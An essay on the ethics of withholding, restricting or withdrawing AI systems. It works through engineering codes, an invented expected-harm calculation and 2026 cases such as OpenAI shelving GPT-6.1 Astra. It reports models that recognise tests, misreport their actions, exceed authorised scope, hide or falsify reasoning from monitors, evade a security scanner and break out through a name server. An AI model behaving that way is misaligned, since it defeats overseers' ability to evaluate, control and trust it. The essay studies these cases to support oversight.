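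The engineers asked NASA to stay within the range of temperatures for which it had evidence, not to prove that the launch was safe. Their request therefore withstands the objection that nobody can prove a complex system safe. The Commission itself accepted that space flight will always carry some risk, and a company that had to remove every doubt would never release anything. But a company can meet the engineers' standard by testing the chatbot in pounds or by releasing a version that accepts only kilograms.

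### NSPE Case 16-5

The NSPE Board of Ethical Review faced a different shortage of evidence in Case 16-5 (*Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, 2017), which concerns a driverless car that does not yet exist. Engineer A is a consultant to a car manufacturer that is considering whether to develop the car's operating system, and he sits on a team that assesses its risks. The team discusses whether, in an unavoidable crash, the software should protect the passengers as far as possible or minimize harm to everyone involved. Under the second design, the car might hit a telephone pole and seriously injure its passengers to avoid killing a cyclist.

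The Board concluded that Engineer A must take a full part in the team, state every safety concern clearly, and look for technical ways to reduce the risks. If necessary, he should propose further study before anyone uses the system. He must also tell the team that the car must above all minimise harm and affect the fewest people.

Much of the reasoning comes from the Board's earlier Case 96-4, about software for nuclear, air-quality and water facilities. The software passed the existing standards, but the engineer knew of draft standards that it might fail. More tests would delay the software by at least six months, cost the client a lot of money and raise the public's utility bills. The Board held that he should recommend the tests on technical grounds alone and let the company weigh the cost separately. This division of work is sensible because if an engineer softens her recommendation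 to suit the launch date, the managers who make the decision never learn how large the risk is.

Case 16-5 gives little help to a developer whose car is a week from sale. It does not define how much doubt makes further study "necessary" or how much study would be enough, and it does not cover a manufacturer that refuses the study. Case 96-4 lists the clause on notifying an authority when someone overrules an engineer and endangers life (Online Ethics Center), but Case 16-5 does not cite it. The Board may have thought the clause premature, since nobody had yet overruled Engineer A.

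The instruction about crashes is also unclear, because minimising harm can conflict with affecting the fewest people. This happens, for example, when a car must either kill one person or break three people's arms. The opinion gives no guidance on probability either, although a real car could only estimate whether the cyclist will swerve.

### Weighing a suspected harm in numbers

The following example is invented, and so are all its figures. A health assistant will have 10 million weekly users. A developer suspects that it will cause serious harm to 1 in 100,000 of them each week, and she puts the chance that she is right at 20 per cent. The expected number of serious harms a week is

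10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.2 = 20.

The true number is 100 a week if she is right and zero if she is wrong. She can reasonably believe that releasing the system is dangerous even though she thinks it is probably harmless.

Delay also has a price. Suppose the assistant would prevent 5 serious harms a week by telling people with urgent symptoms to see a doctor. Suppose too that four weeks of testing would certainly find the fault if it exists, that the company would fix it at once, and that testing takes as long whether or not the system is on sale. A four-week delay then avoids 80 expected harms and gives up 20 that the assistant would have prevented, so the company should wait. The answer changes with the numbers:

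| Change to the example | Expected harms caused per week | Harms prevented per week | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | Delay |
| Chance of being right is 5% | 5 | 5 | Even |
| Chance of being right is 2% | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Harm strikes 1 user in 1,000,000 | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Assistant prevents 30 harms a week | 20 | 30 | Release |
| Only 1 million weekly users | 2 | 0.5 | Delay |

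Having more users multiplies a system's harms and benefits alike, so it does not change which is greater. But it does justify spending more on testing, since a test costs about the same for one million users as for ten million.

A narrow restriction can be better than either choice in the table, even when the evidence of harm is weak. Suppose the suspected fault lies in one function, which accounts for 1 of the 5 harms the system prevents each week. Switching off that function avoids all the expected harm and gives up only 1 prevented harm a week. This is still the best option when the chance that the suspicion is right is 2 per cent, which is too low to justify a full delay.

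The assumption about testing matters even more. If the company stopped looking for the fault once the product was on sale, and the fault lasted a year, a 2 per cent chance of the fault would mean 104 expected harms, compared with 20 from a four-week delay. The company can defend an early release at 2 per cent only if it will keep testing after release.

The calculation also rests on some unstated judgements. It gives harms the company causes the same weight as harms it fails to prevent. If the company counts the harms it causes double, the break-even chance falls from 5 per cent to 2.5. The calculation leaves out small benefits, such as time saved for millions of people, and the possibility that users would turn to a rival's product during the delay. The 20 per cent is also one person's estimate. A colleague who estimated 4 per cent would reach the opposite answer, and neither could easily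 show that the other was wrong. The calculation is most useful for identifying which number people disagree about, so that someone can test it.

### The duty to look for harm

If companies had to act only when they had evidence of harm, a company that never tested its systems would have no evidence and could release anything. Thompson excuses ignorance only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so a company could still be morally at fault for failing to test. The codes also impose duties that do not depend on having evidence of harm. The IEEE Computer Society code requires adequate testing (3.10) and makes engineers responsible for detecting errors as well as correcting them (6.08). The AAAI code gives AI professionals a duty to see that someone develops standards of care for systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, where no suitable standards exist (3.7).

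Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company owes the users of its AI assistant duties like those of a trustee, including a duty of care, because they cannot inspect how the company tests or monitors the assistant and come to rely on the company's judgement as they keep using it. Lange sees monitoring for aggregate harm as one way to meet these duties, which a company can breach even if no user is harmed. The argument covers assistants that a company hosts and people use over months, and it does not settle what the makers of downloadable models owe.

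Monitoring matters because individual users can't tell how often a rare harm occurs. If there are a hundred bad doses among 10 million users, a parent may see one of them, but only the company can see them all. ACM's code also limits this monitoring, because it allows a company to collect only the minimum personal information necessary.

Testing before release usually takes many trials to find a rare harm. Suppose each trial carries the same 1-in-100,000 risk as a user's week in the example. Even if the developer's suspicion is right, she has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 trials, so a clean result should lower her estimate of the chance that she is right only slightly, from 20 per cent to 19.8 per cent. She needs about 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm. If all of those were clean, her estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. She can find a fault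 with far fewer trials if she aims them at the suspected cause, such as weights in pounds.

These figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it does with real users. Recent models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently as a result.

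The difficulty has already affected release decisions. In an OpenAI test that gives models a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, never did. Astra may be much safer, or it may have done better partly because it recognises such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, went further about its own tests of Astra. It concluded that, given how often the model recognised tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment or misalignment (quoted in Transformer). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model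 so often mentioned being tested.

Recognizing that it is being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught Astra writing malicious code and inventing identities in a simulated setting, but that the model often considered that the setting might not be real. It might have acted differently if it had believed the setting was real.

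Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller than these cases imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was tested. A high score for detecting tests is therefore weak evidence that a model's test results are false.

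How much an engineer should discount a test that finds no fault depends on the fault she is looking for. A model that confuses pounds with kilograms will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test, so she can trust the result. She has much more reason to discount a clean result when testing for deception or for exceeding authorised limits, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test. For those faults, a clean result may not give her the well-founded belief she needs to approve a release, though it also gives her no danger to report.

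The company can often get better evidence than that by comparing test results with records of real use or by working on the model's internals. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access to do this, so the duty to try it falls mainly on the company.

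## Withholding a system when there is commercial pressure to release it

Refusing to approve a doubtful system is harder when a lot depends on the release date. Suppose the company behind the children's medicine chatbot has announced a Monday launch, a competitor plans to release a similar product that week, and investors are waiting for the first month's sales. The tester reported the dosing error on the Thursday before the launch, and fixing it properly and running new tests would take three weeks.

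### The duty to withhold

For the tester, withholding the system means not approving it. She should not sign the release form, mark the dosing tests as passed, or write a summary that leaves out the error. The IEEE Computer Society code also applies to the summary, since it requires engineers to be accurate about the software they work on and to avoid misleading claims (6.07). If the launch meeting treats silence as agreement, she has to object aloud. Because a manager can do little with general unease, she should also write down a specific condition that would change her mind, such as a corrected version that gives the right dose in 2,000 trials with mixed units.

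She has done her part once she has refused and explained why, even if the company launches anyway. The people who decide on release, whether an executive, a committee or the board, have more responsibility. They fulfil their duty only if they keep the system off the market until it meets the condition, which they need to set before they see the results. If a committee learns that the chatbot gets 3 per cent of doses wrong and only then decides that 3 per cent is acceptable, it hasn't tested the chatbot against any standard.

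### Which reasons for delay count

Danger to life and health is the clearest reason in the codes for delaying a release. Other reasons are failed tests, breached standards, foreseeable misuse, and unpredictable risks that the company will not keep reassessing. Clause 1.03 of the IEEE Computer Society code adds reduced privacy, reduced quality of life and harm to the environment.

None of the five codes lists a competitor's launch or an investor's deadline as an exception. Cost and time do count in ordinary trade-offs. Under the IEEE Computer Society code, engineers should aim for high quality, acceptable cost and a reasonable schedule, and make significant trade-offs clear to the employer (3.01). The code therefore gives the tester no basis for delaying the chatbot because its answers are wordy, or simply because she thinks parents should ring a pharmacist instead. She can argue the second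 point inside the company, but it is a disagreement about what people should want, not a danger they don't know about.

Companies also withhold products for reasons other than protecting the public. In September 2026, while OpenAI was considering a slowdown for safety reasons, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The codes neither require nor forbid a pause to save computing power. Outsiders may struggle to tell such a pause from one made for safety, which is a good reason for companies to publish the condition a withheld system must meet before release.

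### The argument from rivals

The manager would probably tell the tester that waiting achieves nothing because of the competition:

1. If the company waits, a rival will soon release a chatbot that is at least as dangerous.
2. Parents will use the rival's chatbot instead, so about as many children will get wrong doses.
3. The company will lose customers and money, and with them its chance to make such products safer.
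4. Waiting therefore costs the company a lot and protects nobody, so it should launch.

The first step is often a guess. The tester knows that her own company's chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms, but nobody there knows whether the rival's does too. Even if the guess is right, the second step doesn't follow, because some parents would use neither product.

The health assistant in the earlier calculation was expected to cause 20 serious harms a week among 10 million users. Suppose the rival's assistant is equally dangerous. If the company stays out, and 8 million people use the rival's assistant while the other 2 million use neither, the expected toll is 16 a week. If the company launches and all 10 million use one product or the other, the toll is 20. Launching reduces the harm only if the company's assistant is clearly safer. If users split evenly between the two, the rival's would have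 to be more than one and two-thirds times as dangerous. These figures leave out the benefits of both products. To argue that launching would reduce harm, the company would need evidence that its own product is safer, and the tester's refusal puts that in doubt.

The rival's managers can make the same argument about the company. Each side might prefer that both wait three weeks, yet each launches because it expects the other to launch. That is at least as good a reason to agree to wait, or to have a regulator make both wait, as it is to launch.

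In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a unilateral commitment to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

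That exception fits the reasoning, since a company well ahead of the field has no rival about to release something equally dangerous. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, and on this reasoning a company in second place could carry on no matter how dangerous its model was. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

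Events since February only partly support Anthropic's prediction that others would carry on. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). OpenAI was therefore willing to stop without a promise from anyone else, but it did so after its own security failures and never for more than two weeks, so this is weak evidence that rivals would match a long pause.

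OpenAI accepts that a company loses ground by holding back alone, and concludes that companies need common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post that proposes a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards in place before passing each one. The post leaves the exact thresholds open. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to work on voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support. At a staff meeting, Altman also raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. If every serious competitor kept to a common rule, the first step of the rival argument would be false.

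The argument about competitors may matter to the people who run a company, but it is not a reason for the tester to approve the chatbot. By approving it, she would be saying that she has good grounds to think it is safe, and a competitor's plans are not evidence of that.

### Finding faults through public use

Another argument for releasing early is that the public will find faults the testers missed. AI companies have long relied on this argument. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "learning from iterative deployment" among the company's principles, meaning that it releases systems in steps and learns from each one. The reasoning is that no test team can think of everything users will type, but a company that watches real use will notice the faults that appear and can correct them quickly because the model runs on its own servers. An earlier release therefore leads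 to a safe product sooner.

Rare harms do appear sooner after release than in trials. In the earlier example, a developer needed about 300,000 trials for a good chance of seeing a harm that affects one user in 100,000, while ten million users would produce such harms within hours. The argument is weaker in assuming that the company would notice them. If the developer's suspicion is right, the health assistant seriously harms 100 people in its first week. If one family in fifty complains, the company hears of two cases and may not connect them with each other or with the product. After 100 injuries, it would have about as much evidence as two vague complaints from a trial would have given it.

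Quick correction also helps only future users, since it cannot undo an injury. It fails altogether if the company has published the model's weights, because the company cannot recall copies that other people run. The argument is strongest for faults that are frequent, visible and minor, such as a chatbot misreading a date format.

Learning from public use never justifies releasing a system with a known fault. The tester has already found the pounds error, so the company doesn't need ten million parents to discover it. A company can often learn a good deal about undiscovered faults from use by its own staff or from a limited release before it releases the system to everyone.

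### The benefits that delay costs

Delay can itself hurt people, and this argument has the most moral weight of the four for early release. Its premises are that the system would do real good, that each week of waiting denies people that good, and that a company that cares about public welfare has to count the people it fails to help as well as those it harms. These premises imply that the company should release the system as soon as the expected good exceeds the expected harm.

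A defender of withholding can accept all of this, because the earlier calculation already counted prevented harms alongside caused ones and favoured release when the suspicion was weak or the benefit large. But the defender should dispute how companies measure the benefit. Companies should compare the new system with whatever people would use in the meantime. A parent without the chatbot can still read the label or ring a pharmacist, so she loses only some convenience during a three-week delay. Likewise, the benefit of a new version of a model already on sale is only its improvement over the old one.

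The people who benefit may also be different from the people who get hurt. Releasing the product on Monday would help parents who weigh their children in kilograms but harm the children of parents who use pounds. Few people would accept that trade if three weeks' work could remove the need for it. The company is also a poor judge of the trade, because every week of delay costs it revenue, which it can easily mistake for public benefit.

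The argument is much stronger when people have no good substitute. A three-week wait can do serious harm to security staff who need a powerful model to find flaws before attackers do. Even then, the company could give the model only to them.

### Whether release is the manager's decision

Finally, the manager could tell the tester that the decision is not hers. A launch depends on contracts, legal advice, other teams' results and how many complaints the support staff can handle, and she sees only part of this. The owners gave the decision to the manager, who answers to them for the result. On this argument, she should not overrule someone who knows the whole matter, so she should state her concern once and then approve the launch when he asks her to.

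The manager's authority to decide doesn't oblige the tester to vouch for something she doesn't believe, even if everything before the last sentence is true. Robert Lund made the mistake of exchanging his engineering judgement for a manager's before the Challenger launch. If the manager wants to launch over the tester's objection, he should do so in his own name, with her refusal on the record. That preserves the division of work in NSPE's Case 96-4, where the engineer gives a technical recommendation and the company weighs the cost separately. It may also make him more careful, because he can't point to her signature if a child is hurt.

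His authority also has a limit. The owners can let him risk their money, but they have no right to let him risk the health of other people's children. The tester should defer to him on price, timing and features, but his position gives him no special standing on whether the public should bear a serious danger that it doesn't know about.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

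Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are more dangerous together, because a user cannot reverse an unauthorised action that the model has not reported.

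Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, likewise describes the standard as a comparison with the previous model on two evaluations. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't tell outsiders how high the bar was. The value of the comparison also depends on how safe the previous model was. That model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale, and in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations it had made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Requiring each version to be no worse than the one before it prevents a decline but doesn't establish that any version is safe enough.

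OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to both Zeff and Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. People who had tested the model declined to vouch for it, and the people in charge of release acted on their concerns, which is how the two duties to withhold should fit together. The reports attribute the final decision to the company and name no individual. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which also answers for revenue, approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

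Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI announced it was scrapping the model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt meant to make the technology look powerful. He answers that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and that OpenAI must have known this. However, the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and planned to build later versions on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The case shows that a company under real pressure will give up some weeks of sales for safety, but it is weaker evidence about what the company would do if it had nothing else to sell or if the fix took a year.

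Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Google, Meta and other companies that are behind have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their models, and he argues that only a regulator with the power to assess models could stop all of them. This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's duty to the public in the meantime, because nobody outside the company can yet block a release.

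OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a fuller account of the company's practice. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short of the standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI tightened these requirements after one of its research models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that stricter security in research has caused significant costs and delays.

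These delays are some evidence that OpenAI's rules constrain it in practice. But OpenAI writes the standard, judges whether the evidence meets it, and can change the rules, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He faulted the company's whole method, writing that it "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that trial and error makes failures inevitable and that the stakes of each failure grow as the systems become more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing.

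He complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, but he didn't blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. As Constantin reports, he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. His essay is in effect a reply to the argument from public use. Learning from failures is sensible only while each failure is small and none could be a catastrophe.

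A spokesperson answered that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address part of the complaint. The November document comes closer to what Robinson wanted, describing four layers of protection, each meant to limit the damage if another fails. It is still unclear whether the company plans slowly enough.

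The GPT-6.1 Astra case could support either side. OpenAI can point out that its tests found the faults before any customer encountered them. Robinson could reply that the company was within weeks of launching a model less honest than the one it would replace.

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI raised a weakness in the comparison with nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. But the company calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex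 behaviour emerges at each level of capability. If that is right, AI companies cannot simply copy the nuclear industry's methods. It would also strengthen Robinson's case for going slowly, since a company that cannot predict what its next model will do has more reason to limit how much depends on it.

### Whether withholding is enough while internal use continues

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios that by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. According to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources said staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal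 use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist, so the report does not establish what share of staff hold this view. Some insiders also think the problems can be fixed. Even so, two dozen accounts are good evidence of a serious dispute among people who know the systems. An engineer who shares these doubts lacks the well-founded belief in safety that the IEEE Computer Society code requires, and should refuse to approve a release.

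An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. So Anthropic has held back at least once since it dropped its promise to do so, although outsiders can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a commitment.

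Withholding the children's medicine chatbot fully protects the public, because the chatbot can hurt a child only through a parent who uses it. But a model that acts as an agent, running programs and using other systems by itself, can do harm even if it has no customers. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model, working on a training task, exploited a badly configured name server to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. The company took two and a half hours to stop the run.

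A model has more access when staff use it than it has in research. At OpenAI, a model used by staff can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, and the company describes the move out of isolation as a large change in risk. Before that move, it tests the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and how easily people can monitor it. It also monitors all staff use of its frontier models. These precautions have not always been enough. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes one that worked around a security scanner and whose reasoning explicitly described the workaround. Each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not. After incidents like this, the company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions.

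Commercial pressure continues after a company decides not to release a model. A model that speeds up the company's research is valuable even if no customer uses it, and rivals will be using theirs in the same way, so the arguments about competition and lost benefits become arguments for internal use. Outside testers and users, who might notice a fault that the staff have missed, may have no access to the model. Keeping the strongest systems inside a few companies would also give only those companies whatever advantage the systems bring.

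The professional codes have no clause on internal use, but some of their wording covers it. Clause 1.03 applies when an engineer approves software and makes no exception for software that only colleagues will run. ACM's principle 2.5 concerns whether to deploy a system, and giving it to several thousand employees with access to the internet is deployment in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, those that reach the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release them. According to Ray, Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra by saying that she wanted models to be safe during internal use as well as after release.

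The people in charge of a system that can act on its own need to decide whether to withhold it both before it leaves isolation for use by staff and again before release. A developer asked to approve either step should apply the same test. If she would refuse to release an agent because it exceeds its authority and hides what it has done, she has no good reason to let it access the company's source code.

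## Restricting access to a system or withdrawing it after release

Suppose the company behind the medicine chatbot postpones the full launch but still wants to offer something on Monday. It could limit the chatbot to pharmacists, switch off dosing advice, or invite a few thousand families to try it. If the chatbot has already launched, the company could return to last month's version instead of taking it down. Each measure protects people against only some harms, so a developer who proposes one needs to know which harm she is trying to prevent.

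### Measures between full release and none

| Measure | Harm it can prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: more users, or stronger versions, step by step | Widespread harm from a fault that appears early | Nobody looks for faults between stages, or later users behave differently from early ones |
| Vetted users | Deliberate misuse by strangers | An approved user misuses the system or passes on access |
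| Disabled functions | Harm that depends on one function | Users reach the same function by another route |
| Usage limits | Misuse that needs volume, such as spam | One answer is enough to do harm, or a user opens more accounts |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Harm that a new version introduced | The earlier version has the same fault |
| Retirement | Further harm from a model the company hosts | People keep copies or move to something worse |

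Usage limits would not prevent the chatbot's dosing error from causing harm, because a single wrong dose can hurt a child. Restricting the chatbot to pharmacists would help more, since a pharmacist may notice a doubled dose, although she might stop checking after a hundred correct ones. The safest option may seem to be disabling dosing advice, but a language model often has no separate dosing function to remove. The company has to train the model to refuse dosing questions or add a filter, and a parent who words the question unusually may still get a dose from the chatbot.

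Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a fault can hurt before someone notices it, but only if someone is looking for faults. In the earlier example, a health assistant seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 users each week, and one affected family in fifty complained. If the company first offers it to 100,000 people for four weeks, it should expect four serious harms but has only about an 8 per cent chance of receiving a complaint about any of them. To learn much from those four weeks, it would have to check the assistant's answers itself or ask users what happened.

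The professional codes contain little about partial release, but one of the hypothetical cases that ACM publishes with its code of ethics involves a similar choice. A medical researcher wants to publish the source code of a tool that links anonymous genetic, clinical and social media records, so that others can check it for bugs. Publication might also help someone identify the patients. ACM suggests he consider sharing the source code only on request and under restricted terms, which would allow the review without making the tool available to everyone.

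A tester who approves a restricted version of a system vouches only for that version. If she approves a chatbot only for use by pharmacists, she should record that limit with her approval, so that nobody can later cite the approval as support for selling the chatbot to parents.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company can restrict, roll back or retire a model only while it controls the computers that run the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it can delete its download page but not the copies on other people's machines. Those people can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, so built-in safeguards may not last. After OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in 2025, Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator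 named Roetzer as saying that nobody could roll back an open-source model this way.

Vetting users offers little protection if those approved receive the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan.

If the company hosts the health assistant, with its 20 expected harms a week, and withdraws it after four weeks, the expected total is 80 harms. If the company publishes the weights and people use copies at the same rate for two years, the total is 2,080. For publishing to cause no more than 80 expected harms, the chance that the developer's suspicion is right would have to be below about 0.8 per cent, instead of 20. The actual difference may be smaller, because some people would switch to a corrected version. The benefits would also last as long as the harms.

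Before publishing a model, a developer therefore has to resolve safety questions that she could otherwise leave partly to monitoring and later repairs. Her reasons for thinking the model safe need to account for what strangers could do with it after removing its safeguards. If she has no such reasons, she should refuse to approve publication, even if she would approve the same model for use on the company's own servers.

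Publishing a model, rather than hosting it, lets outside researchers examine it closely and prevents any company from taking it away from people who depend on it. These are good reasons to publish a model whose worst misuse would do little harm.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages. When it announced the model on 14 February, it published a version with 124 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, listed misuses that OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

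Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to assess the dangers of the larger GPT-2 models. A Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

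That last finding is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies. The delay also protected the public for less time than OpenAI had planned, because two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the full model in August. By November, OpenAI was withholding a model whose replica people could already download.

Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and they were probably right. But nobody had good evidence in February, and waiting nine months for a text generator did the public little harm. Staged release would be riskier with current models, because releasing the smaller versions first is informative only if the larger one behaves like them, and OpenAI now warns that new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

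### Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to users it chose. The model is general-purpose, but it is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released the model fully, anyone could have used it to look for ways into other people's computers.

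Anthropic instead gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The launch partners were eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing what the model could do, its first for a model that it did not sell.

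Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The total is good evidence that the model reached people who could use it well. It doesn't show how many flaws they had repaired, and attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed. Willison, an independent developer, thought the restriction necessary but expected other models to have similar abilities before long, so the partners had limited time to make repairs and couldn't know how much.

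Limiting a system to selected users excludes other people. Under ACM's principle 3.7, leaders whose systems become part of society's infrastructure should set policies for fair access, including for people who may have been excluded. Anthropic can reasonably defend limiting access to its partners, because a repair to a widely used browser protects everyone who installs it and each extra user adds a chance of misuse. But a hospital doesn't get this protection for software that no partner maintains.

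Governments can also cut off vetted users' access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a period when a successor, Mythos 5, was unavailable. After the government lifted export controls, Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Security teams that rely on such a model need a plan for working without it.

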